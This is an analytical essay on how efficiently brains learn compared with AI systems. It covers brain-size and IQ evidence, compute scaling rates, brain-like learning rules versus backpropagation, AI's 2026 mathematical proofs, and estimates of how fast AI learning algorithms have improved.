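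Researchers disagree about whether human evolution also rearranged the cortex. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and abstract thought, makes up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. That would be a change in architecture as well as size. But those percentages come from a much older anatomical study, and Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* describes work by Herculano-Houzel's group that found the same proportion of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of people and other primates.

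Neuron counts are less certain than people often assume. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the figure of 86 billion comes from just four men's brains. Another laboratory used the same method on five women's brains and found 62 to 72 billion. Across both studies, people had between about two and three and a half times as many neurons as the estimate for chimpanzees, so the argument from species still holds. But among the five women, heavier brains didn't clearly have more neurons. Five brains are too few to settle this, but if the same is true of people in general, volume is a poor measure of a brain's computation.

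### What ten times the computation does for AI

AI models have improved much more slowly with computation than the brain-size calculation suggests. Greenblatt compared the exam results of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in standard deviations (SD) of human scores. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SD higher on the SAT (a US college entrance test), 1.2 SD higher on the law-school admission test and 1.9 SD higher on a calculus exam. It had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so it improved by around 1 SD for each tenfold increase.

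OpenAI's reasoning models followed a similar pattern. In competitive programming and in a mathematics contest for school students, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

The rate looks higher for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best. Greenblatt estimates that it gained 1.9 SD from a little under three times the computation, or about 4 SD per OOM. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and a larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. Greenblatt settles on a range of 2 to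 4 SD per OOM. The program also looked many moves ahead while playing, and without that search the rate might be closer to 1.

For AI that already matches top researchers, Greenblatt's best guess is a gain of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute. In this estimate, the same increase in compute would also provide three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast, so using all of it on ability would give a slightly higher rate. He gives more weight to the past trend in AI models than to evidence from brains, because he expects automated AI research to continue that trend at first. The brain-size calculation raises his estimate only a little.

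### Why people differ so much

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both machine learning and theoretical neuroscience, describes a puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. In neural networks, performance improves slowly with size. Human brains vary less than twofold in size, and people get similar amounts of experience. If brains scale similarly, people should all be about equally able.

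DeepMind's formula predicts that a network with 12% more parameters will have only about 4% less of the error that comes from limited size. A brain is short of data rather than synapses, so the same increase would reduce its total error by only about 0.02%. Yet one person in a few hundred can do mathematics that most people could never follow, and some savants can do enormous calculations in their heads even though they struggle with everyday tasks.

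One possible explanation is that small reductions in error produce large gains in ability. Suppose one person gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time and another 98%. They will do almost equally well on one-step problems, but on 100-step problems the first will succeed 37% of the time and the second only 13%. If this is why people differ so much, even a modest improvement in an algorithm could have large effects.

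It may also be that human differences are small and only look large to us. IQ tests leave out everything that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a cup, and everything that nobody can do, such as factorising a 200-digit number without paper. Millidge thinks this is only part of the answer, because some people can invent new technology and others cannot.

Millidge's third suggestion is that harmful mutations make some brains noisier than others. Noise would have little effect on a quick task such as recognising a face but could ruin a long chain of reasoning. A noisy brain would also need more time to detect a signal reliably, which might be why people with higher IQs tend to react faster.

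The last possibility is that some people's brains have architectures that learn better than others. Millidge doubts this because such differences should be visible in brain scans and should sort people into distinct types. IQ scores instead follow a smooth bell curve, as they would if many small effects added up.

A commenter offered a better version of this idea. AI developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network, and a poor choice can badly hurt performance. The brain must have similar settings, such as how strongly a synapse changes when one neuron fires a few milliseconds after another. Genes could adjust these gradually, without creating distinct types of brain. Millidge agreed that this was more likely than differences in architecture. This explanation also best supports the argument from exceptional people, because it would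 mean that changing a few settings could make the same network learn much better.

The same commenter, whose eight-year-old once interrupted an unrelated dinner conversation to announce a discovery about exponents, thinks motivation matters at least as much. A child who thinks about mathematics all day gets far more practice at it than a child who thinks about people. Millidge replied that general ability is partly independent of interests, since people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

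Brain volume may also be the wrong measure of size for this puzzle. Three studies in the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* found that the number of neurons in the cortex varies at least twofold between people, and in one of them it ranged from 10 to 25 billion. If these counts are accurate, people differ more in hardware than their brain volumes suggest, so differences in algorithms have less to explain. But *Beyond a bigger brain* combined measurements from several kinds of structural brain scan, including total volume, and could account for only about 20% of the variation in general ability.

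### How much computation an exceptional person is worth

We can use these exchange rates to estimate how much extra computation an average brain's algorithm would need to match a person with an IQ of 145.

| SD of ability per OOM of computation | Extra computation worth 3 SD |
|---|---|
| 6 (brain size, uncorrected) | 3 times |
| 3 (brain size, corrected) | 10 times |
| 1.2 (Greenblatt's estimate for AI) | 300 times |
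| 1 (AI models from GPT-3.5 to o3) | 1,000 times |

The less each OOM of computation helps, the more computation it would take to match the advantage of exceptional people. The correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ implies that people with an IQ of 145 have brains that are, on average, less than 10% larger than normal, so very little of their advantage comes from size. If most of the rest comes from a better algorithm, a gain of around tenfold must be possible on roughly the same hardware. The higher figures at the bottom of the table depend on whether brains gain as little from extra computation as AI models do.

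Forethought's conversion, in which doubling the computation adds about 30 IQ points, equals 6.6 standard deviations (SD) per order of magnitude (OOM) of computation. That is higher than even Greenblatt's uncorrected figure. At 3 SD per OOM, the same 100-point improvement would be worth about 170 times as much computation instead of ten, so Forethought's factor of 3 to 10 for combining human variants may be too low. But exceptional people are direct evidence for only about one OOM of improvement over the average brain, far less than the four to ten OOMs that Forethought expects in total.

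Some of their advantage comes from upbringing and culture rather than the algorithm. During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, which is too fast for genetic change. Better schooling, nutrition and health can evidently raise scores by 2 SD over a century while the algorithm stays the same. Discoveries depend even more on culture. Albert Einstein could not have developed general relativity without geometry that others had worked out decades earlier. Fame also exaggerates the differences between people, because the first person to make a discovery usually gets nearly all the credit, even if several others were close behind.

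Luck during development probably also matters. Identical twins have nearly the same genes and usually grow up together, but their IQ scores differ. A commenter on Millidge's essay compares brains to networks trained with slightly random settings on faulty chips that each make different mistakes. If luck were the whole explanation, a developer would have to train many systems and keep the best. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, so finding a system that exceptional would take about 740 lifetimes of computation, or 7×10^26 FLOP. The developer could then copy it, but its learning algorithm would be no better than anyone else's.

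IQ is also a poor scale for abilities far beyond the human range. It ranks people against each other, so 15 points near the average need not represent the same gain in ability as 15 points near the top. Only about one person in a billion would be 6 SD above the average. To describe higher levels, Greenblatt imagines choosing the best person from many copies of the Earth. In a profession with two million members, someone 6 SD above the middle would be the best from 500 Earths, and someone at 7 SD the best from 400,000. He expects human variation to run out somewhere between 7 and 9 SD because human brains have physical limits.

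AI could go further. Greenblatt thinks the best Go program that developers could train with 10^25 FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, though the program would also have had far more practice.

If harmful mutations explain most of the variation in IQ, exceptional people's brains have the same basic design as everyone else's, with fewer faults in how it is carried out. Millidge suggests that a brain without such mutations could be much more able than anyone who has ever lived. Selecting embryos for higher IQ would then bring diminishing gains as people approached that level, unless their brains also became much larger. A developer who reproduced the brain's algorithm in software could leave out the faults from the start.

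But mutations are probably only part of the explanation. Studies like those Lee and Morris describe mostly detect variants that many healthy people carry, and have found hundreds that each slightly affect IQ. Some of these variants may be different settings of the same algorithm. In that case, a developer could also try settings that human genes can't produce.

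## How similar to the brain's a learning algorithm must be

A developer can test new settings of the brain's algorithm only in a program that has those settings. Suppose neuroscientists found that children learn faster if their synapses respond more strongly when one neuron fires a few milliseconds after another. That finding might help a program that also adjusts its connections by the timing of signals, but it would be useless for today's language models, which have no such timing to adjust.

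The argument that AI could learn much more than the brain from the same amount of computation assumes that AI algorithms are, or can become, similar enough to the brain's for findings about one to apply to the other. How much similarity is needed depends on the finding.

### Four grades of similarity

People who call a learning algorithm brain-like may mean that it shares any of these with the brain:

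1. Results: with the same computation and data, it reaches the same level of ability.
2. Scaling behaviour: its ability rises at the same rate when it gets more computation, more data or a larger network.
3. Learning rule: it changes its connections in the same way in response to experience.
4. Architecture and drives: it has the same kinds of parts, connected in the same way, and finds the same things rewarding.

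An algorithm can match the brain in one of these respects but not another. For many networks, the error that training can still remove falls roughly as 1/C^α, where C is the amount of computation and α measures how much extra computation helps. Suppose a brain and a program do equally well after 10^24 FLOP, but α is 0.1 for the brain and 0.05 for the program. With 100 times as much computation, the brain's algorithm would eliminate 37% of its remaining removable error and the program only 21%. Two learners with the same α can also need very different amounts of computation to reach the same error.

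| Conclusion | What AI must share with the brain |
|---|---|
| Some algorithm can reach human level on the brain's budget | Nothing |
| An AI trained on that budget will be about as capable as a person | Results |
| A larger or better-tuned network will gain as much as a larger or better-tuned brain | Scaling behaviour |
| Correcting a weakness in how synapses change will also improve AI | Learning rule |
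| An AI given one person's experience will develop human abilities and interests | Architecture and drives, as well as the learning rule |

The first conclusion holds even if every AI developer uses an algorithm completely unlike the brain's, because the brain itself is the working example. But it doesn't show whether developers' current algorithms could do what the brain does.

Forethought's comparison of AI with the brain requires only that the two produce similar results. As a rough convention, it treats a FLOP of AI computation as equivalent to a FLOP of brain computation. This is reasonable for comparing two learners at one level of ability, but we can't use it to predict how ten times as much computation would affect either of them.

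### One set of scaling laws or two

Cannell makes the much stronger claim that brains and artificial networks work on the same principles and follow the same scaling laws. In his view, ability depends mostly on how much computation and good data the learner gets.

To support this, Cannell ranked a mixed list of brains and AI systems by ability and found much the same order when he ranked them by the computation each used to learn. He estimates that a honey bee uses 10^17 FLOP, a raven 2×10^22 and a person 10^25 (ten times the usual estimate). The closest match is in vision. CLIP, OpenAI's image network, used about 10^21 FLOP, roughly the same as an owl monkey's visual cortex uses in early life. Cannell judges that CLIP recognises images somewhat better than the monkey and less well than a person.

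But the list spans 14 orders of magnitude, from a roundworm at 10^11 FLOP to a person at 10^25. An algorithm that wasted 99% of its operations would shift by only two orders of magnitude, and the ranking would look almost the same. Cannell also had to use his own judgment to compare a program that plays Minecraft with a cat. His list is good evidence that learners with far more computation tend to be more capable, but it is too coarse to show that brains and networks benefit equally from ten times more computation.

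When a critic asked how he knew that the scaling laws applied to both, Cannell argued from theory that learning is a search through possible circuits, and that a learner with more capacity and more time can search more of them. That may well be true of any neural network, but two learners that search the same number of circuits can still find very different ones if their architectures make different circuits easy to reach.

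The evidence on brain size also fits Cannell's claim badly. The sibling studies suggest that brains gain about 2 to 4 standard deviations of ability per order of magnitude of computation, while AI models have gained about one. DeepMind's formula predicts that a larger brain with the same experience should be hardly more capable than a smaller one. Differences in what the tests measure might explain some of this, but at face value brains and AI models scale differently.

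Byrnes thinks the brain's cortex runs an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and says that language models lack it. He points out that neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's six layers do. If one of them were complete and correct, programmers could turn it into software that sees, talks and invents things, but so far there are only toy simulations.

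As an example of what the missing algorithm can do, Byrnes notes that a person who has never used a particular remote-controlled robot can pick up the controls and improve rapidly within a few hours, without anyone running a research project on how people should control robots. He expects future AI to learn new tasks in the same way.

Cannell and Byrnes agree that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm but disagree about whether AI researchers have already found it. Cannell thinks deep learning is essentially the same algorithm, while Byrnes thinks it is a different one that developers have made useful with huge amounts of computation and effort.

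The failure of the theories that Byrnes mentions shows that neuroscientists don't understand the cortex, but its algorithm could still turn out to be close to one that engineers already use. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes gives an example of a really different algorithm, which would explain its experience by inferring small programs with probabilities attached. He assumes this for the sake of argument and says he doesn't fully believe it.

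### Why language models' curves might not apply

Byrnes's other argument concerns the human text that language models learn from. In their main stage of training, they learn to predict what comes next in a vast amount of this text, which he describes as imitation. A model that often sees a certain reply to a certain question will start giving that reply, whereas a person who hears it may ask what the speaker means.

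If models get most of their ability from imitation, their scaling curves measure how quickly a network learns what people have already written. Extending those curves would then be a poor way to predict how quickly a brain-like learner improves at working things out for itself.

However, language models also learn by trial and error. Developers give them mathematics or programming problems and reinforce whatever leads to correct answers. When a reader asked Byrnes why he wrote about language models as if they only imitated, he agreed that he had been a bit sloppy in moving between several claims. The argument from imitation is therefore strongest for models trained only to imitate, and weaker for the models people use.

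Developers might also combine imitation with brain-like learning. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a brain-like algorithm would probably do better if it were also trained to imitate the best data, using 10^26 FLOP. Byrnes suspects that forced imitation would get in the way, because a person who automatically repeated whatever others said would find it harder to notice what made no sense. Nobody can test either view until a brain-like algorithm exists.

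### LSTMs and Transformers

Scaling curves differ even between artificial neural networks, such as LSTMs and Transformers. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can directly access every earlier word in the passage.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as the Transformers did, but they stopped benefiting from extra context after roughly 100 words or parts of words, while the Transformers kept improving. The Transformers' advantage increased as the networks grew.

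LSTMs and Transformers both learned by backpropagation to predict the next word in the same sort of text, but sharing a learning rule was evidently not enough to give them the same scaling behaviour. Byrnes uses the comparison to argue that a new kind of algorithm could make today's scaling curves irrelevant. The comparison is also a good reason not to assume that the brain's curve matches a Transformer's, since brains differ from Transformers in many more ways than LSTMs do.

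The comparison supports only part of Byrnes's position, though. Researchers reached a better scaling curve by changing how a network remembers earlier words and keeping almost everything else the same. If a change that small can alter the scaling curve, AI may not need a completely new algorithm to match or beat the brain's curve.

### Whether backpropagation beats the brain

Hinton spent decades looking for the brain's equivalent of backpropagation, and he used to assume that AI would improve as it became more like the brain. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had changed his mind. He reasoned that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 contains hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

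At 3.6 bits per parameter, a neural network with a trillion parameters can store about 3.6×10^12 bits. Byrnes's upper estimate for an adult brain is 10^11 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. By these figures, the network can store 3,600 times as much per connection as the brain does.

But storage per connection is only one way to compare learners. GPT-4 was trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read, and a brain can't store facts it has never encountered. Backpropagation may be better at packing a huge amount of data into a small network, while the brain's method may be better at learning a lot from a little data. Hinton replies to the second point that a trained language model can also learn a new task from a few examples. That is a fair point about learning new tasks, but it leaves out the trillions of words the model was first trained on.

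Knowing what the brain does would help us judge which method is better. One long-standing objection to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation is that the algorithm sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried signals forwards. Synapses work in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths.

A network's backward connections may not have to match its forward ones exactly for it to learn. In 2016, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust until the random ones carry useful information. This worked well on simple tasks, but in 2018 Bartunov and colleagues found that it did far worse than backpropagation at recognising photographs in ImageNet. In 2019, Akrout and colleagues came close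 to backpropagation on ImageNet by letting the backward connections learn to match the forward ones.

In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues suggest that the brain might learn without sending separate error signals. Feedback from higher areas could push a neuron's activity towards a more useful level, and each synapse could then change according to the difference between the old activity and the new. Each synapse would need only local information, but the network would change in roughly the same direction as it would under backpropagation.

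### Local rules that might learn better

In predictive coding, each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next, and some neurons represent the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network's activity settles until these differences are as small as possible, and then the connections change to reduce what remains. Whittington and Bogacz showed in 2017 that under some conditions this changes the connections in almost the same way as backpropagation.

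Other researchers think the brain's differences from backpropagation may be an advantage. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes a principle called prospective configuration, in which a network first infers what its activity should have been, then changes its connections to make that activity more likely next time.

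They illustrate it with a bear that goes fishing. The sight of a river makes the bear expect both the sound of water and the smell of salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it can't hear the water but can still smell the salmon. Backpropagation weakens the connections that made the bear expect the sound. Some of these connections also make it expect the smell, so that expectation weakens too. With prospective configuration, the network predicts this side effect and adjusts other connections to prevent it.

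In simulations, networks that used this principle learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation when they saw one example at a time, and forgot less when the task changed. Their behaviour also matched some surprising results from learning experiments on people and rats. If brains learn this way, that might help explain why a child needs so few examples.

Learning from fewer examples doesn't necessarily take less computation. On an ordinary chip, the network may need many rounds of calculation to settle before each change. If it needed half as many examples as backpropagation but 20 times as much computation for each, it would use ten times as much computation in total. A brain may avoid these repeated calculations because its neurons settle by themselves, all at the same time.

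These rules have also been hard to use in large networks. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti et al.) found that predictive coding could match backpropagation on small image networks but got worse as the networks became deeper. Innocenti and colleagues (2025) found a way to train predictive-coding networks with more than 100 layers, but tested them on simple image tasks. No rule of this kind has trained a leading language model, so nobody knows how one would compare with backpropagation at that scale.

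Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama tracked individual synapses while mice learned to press a lever (*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, 2025). On a neuron's upper branches, a synapse tended to grow stronger if nearby synapses were active with it. On the lower branches, strengthening depended on whether the neuron itself fired. A single neuron therefore seems to follow at least two learning rules, so it may be a mistake to look for one rule that an AI would have to copy.

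In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (2026), Francioni, Harnett and colleagues looked for teaching signals specific to individual neurons. They gave mice a task that the animals could control only through the activity of a few chosen neurons. Activity in some of these neurons brought the reward closer, and activity in the others pushed it further away. The signals reaching a neuron's outer branches differed according to which effect it had. Backpropagation needs this kind of individual feedback, which a single burst of dopamine sent to the whole area couldn't provide. Many other learning rules need it too, including predictive coding, so the result doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation.

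This evidence makes it less likely that the brain is limited to a very crude learning rule, but developers can't yet copy fixes from the brain with any confidence.

### Similar representations from different learners

Many studies compare what brains and networks have learned rather than how they learn. Researchers show both the same pictures or sentences, then test whether they can predict the brain's activity from the network's. They often can, which Cannell takes as strong evidence that the two work the same way.

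But many different networks pass this test about equally well. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 vision models with scans of people's visual cortex. Models with quite different architectures predicted the scans about equally well, while the pictures they had trained on made more difference. Edges, faces and animals are part of the world, so any good learner will probably represent them somehow.

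Networks don't keep becoming more like the brain as they get larger, either. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 vision models for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. As the models grew, their answers became steadily more like people's, but their match to neural activity levelled off.

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found something similar for language in *From Language to Cognition*. Early in training, models became more like the brain's language areas as they learned grammar. Later, their reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving, but their similarity to those areas increased little. That might be because people reason with other parts of the brain, which the comparison left out.

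The levelling-off shows that networks can become more capable without becoming more brain-like. This matters for a ceiling because, if networks could improve only by copying the brain more closely, we would expect them to stop improving at the brain's own level of performance.

### AlphaZero and the limits of imitation

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi without studying human games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, is a cleaner test of how much imitation matters. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares two DeepMind networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict the moves of human experts and the other trained through games against itself. The self-play network was worse at predicting human moves, but it was the stronger player within 24 hours.

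Both networks learned by backpropagation, so the difference came from what they were learning to do. This supports Byrnes's view that imitation holds a learner back. It also shows that an ordinary deep network can far surpass people when it has something better than imitation to learn from. Byrnes believes the brain relies mainly on trial and error and planning ahead. AlphaZero does both, so in that respect it is more like the brain than a language model is, even though its network has nothing like a cortex.

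McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero's network also represented concepts from human chess, such as whether the king is safe, although nobody had taught it any. Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that used them. A learner that shares neither the brain's architecture nor its experience can therefore develop both familiar and unfamiliar concepts, at least in a game.

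AlphaZero's success is only weak evidence that networks can learn without a reliable source of feedback, because board games have exact rules and a definite winner. A program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each. By contrast, a person who founds companies gets only a handful of attempts and may never learn which decision made a company fail.

### Children who made a language

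In the late 1970s, the Nicaraguan government opened a school for deaf children in Managua. Most of the pupils had grown up among hearing people and knew no sign language, only a few gestures they used at home. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish. In the playground, the children combined their gestures into a shared system, and younger pupils who joined later turned it into a full language.

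*Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) compared how people described a character rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans usually showed the rolling and the downward movement in one gesture. Younger deaf signers often used two signs in a row, one for rolling and one for going down. Having a separate sign for rolling lets a signer reuse it in many other sentences.

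The children can't have copied this from adults, because no adult was doing it. They also had no one to tell them which grammar was correct. This makes them a better example than AlphaZero of the open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind. He asks what would happen if millions of language models spent thousands of years in a sealed virtual world with no new human data. People in that position invented language and science, and he predicts that the models would not.

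The children's learning algorithm was only part of the reason for their success. Deaf children who live apart from one another have the same learning algorithm, but they usually develop only simple systems of gestures. The pupils in Managua had each other to talk to, and they badly wanted to be understood.

An experiment with artificial networks shows how much such drives can matter. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni and colleagues rewarded two networks for passing information to each other and let them invent their own code. Human languages tend to use short words for common things, but the networks gave common things long names, because longer messages were easier to tell apart and took the speaker no extra effort. When the researchers added a penalty for long messages to the reward, without changing the learning rule, the code became more like a human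 language.

This is a reason to separate drives from the learning rule. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, suspects that language models mainly lack something like these deeper regions. If so, developers might supply most of what is missing by adding parts to a language model, without discovering how the cortex learns.

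### What the proofs of 2026 change

In 2025, Byrnes argued that language models lacked the core of intelligence and predicted that they would never carry out large, open-ended projects by themselves, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He expected them to struggle with ideas far from their training data, but he did not say that they would be unable to prove theorems.

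The first important mathematical results of 2026 fitted his view fairly well. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model solved it. One specialist who had worked on the problem for years was surprised that the proof avoided a step that people attempting the problem had taken since 1935.

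In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, an essay from the Mathematical Association of America, credits the model with taking seriously the possibility that Erdős was wrong and working through known approaches until it found a counterexample. As late as August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

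Much bigger results followed. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists a September proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids, and hundreds of further solutions in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, in 17.4 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean.

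Human researchers still set the agenda and suggest the first strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). But Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks AI has now overtaken people in what is arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

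The result is impressive as a test of ability whether or not anyone can follow the argument, because the theorem is proved either way. De Toffoli and Duede call the achievement empty because they think a proof should help people understand why something is true, which is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for.

Byrnes answered the argument from mathematics before the autumn's proofs, in the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). He accepts that language models have achieved impressive things, but says that they mostly use concepts from their training data and have not come up with useful new ones. He also stresses the role of Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so a model can try many ideas and keep only those that work, whereas people invented mathematics for thousands of years without such a program.

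To show what he thinks is missing, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it several textbooks on the subject to read while it works. He predicts it would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A student would need weeks or months to learn the subject, but the connections in the student's brain would change along the way, so a page that made no sense in the first week would be clear by the fifth. A language model's connections normally stay fixed while it works, so he thinks it would read every page with only a beginner's understanding of the subject.

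One reader replied that a model can write notes for itself. A network with 100 layers can perform only 100 steps in a row before it produces a word, but after 10,000 words it has performed a million. Byrnes thinks this doesn't help, because the notes would be as hard for the model to understand as the textbook. Each word in the notes also carries little information. A word chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers. The reader thought training might teach a model to write notes that suit its own way of reading, though perhaps inefficiently.

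The autumn's proofs weaken Byrnes's position but don't refute it. If models can use only concepts they already had to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for over a century, then needing new concepts is a much less serious limitation than he suggested. The proofs may also contain new concepts. McBurnett says that no human has read all 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Byrnes's claim about concepts will be wrong if mathematicians eventually find an idea there as useful as the matrix, but it will stand for now if they find an enormous assembly of familiar techniques.

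The proof also undermines Byrnes's comparison between an undiscovered learning algorithm and the unsolved Riemann hypothesis. He is still right that valuable ideas can stay hidden, since this proof took 167 years to find. But it is now harder to argue that the algorithm will stay out of reach, because the search can use the same AI systems that found the proof.

None of this shows that the models learn as brains do, or as efficiently. The proofs are evidence about what artificial networks can achieve with much more computation than a brain uses, but they don't show how much a network could learn from 10^24 FLOP.

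Language models may also acquire the capacity for real continual learning, which Byrnes says they lack. One commenter points to a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's connections, so the model no longer needs the document in its input. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but another commenter suggests that it might qualify if the changes were large enough, perhaps as large as the model itself.

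Even if AI needs a new approach, it may not have to start from scratch. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how new the approach would have to be. It lists the discoveries that led to today's language models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to the Transformer in 2017 and models that reason step by step in 2024. An algorithm that branched off after the Transformer could reuse nearly everything developers have built. One that shared only the neural networks of the 1950s with today's models would have to replace most of it, and today's scaling curves would be a poor guide to how well it learned.

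## How fast AI learning algorithms have improved

Forethought estimates a gap of two to six orders of magnitude between AI and human learning. How long AI would take to close it depends on how fast AI learning algorithms improve. Published estimates range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because researchers count different things as algorithmic progress and test for equal performance in different ways.

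Most of these rates are compute-equivalent gains per year. If a 2026 method matches a 2024 method's performance using a tenth of the computation, the gain is tenfold over two years, or about 3.2 times a year.

### Loss and benchmarks

Many researchers define the level of performance by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it assigns "chocolate" 40%, its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, or 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over every word in a large sample.

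Other researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions. One benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then chose the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The predicted score is

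1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Pretraining loss and benchmarks can give very different rates of progress for the same pair of models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. By that measure, OpenAI made no progress between them. But o3 scores 0.74 units higher on the benchmark scale, which is about 16 months of progress at the average rate. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect it.

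The measured gain also depends on how much computation the researcher uses for the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. With the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 algorithms would produce a smaller model that the 2025 algorithms could match with 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so the gain is only 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that the rumoured tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from comparisons at the newer, larger scale.

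### Estimates from published models

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, after analysing hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which computation became steadily more useful over time. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Over the whole period, the central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold.

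A weakness of this method is that nobody ran the old and new algorithms side by side. If developers tended to use their best algorithms in their biggest training runs, some of the improvement attributed to algorithms may have come from the size of the runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this bias could reduce the total about tenfold. That would leave a gain of around 2,200-fold, or roughly twofold a year.

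Image recognition algorithms seem to have improved more slowly. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 per year.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues used benchmarks to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. Their estimates were higher than those from earlier work, but broadly consistent with them. We would expect higher estimates because benchmark scores also reflect improvements in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

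Aaron Scher got a much higher figure in December 2025 by looking at how quickly developers catch up with earlier frontier models. By this estimate, the training computation needed to match such a model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months.

Distillation probably accounts for some of this, since the comparison leaves out the computation that trained the larger model. Developers also tune their models for popular benchmarks. A model trained on similar questions can match an older model's score and still be worse at most other things.

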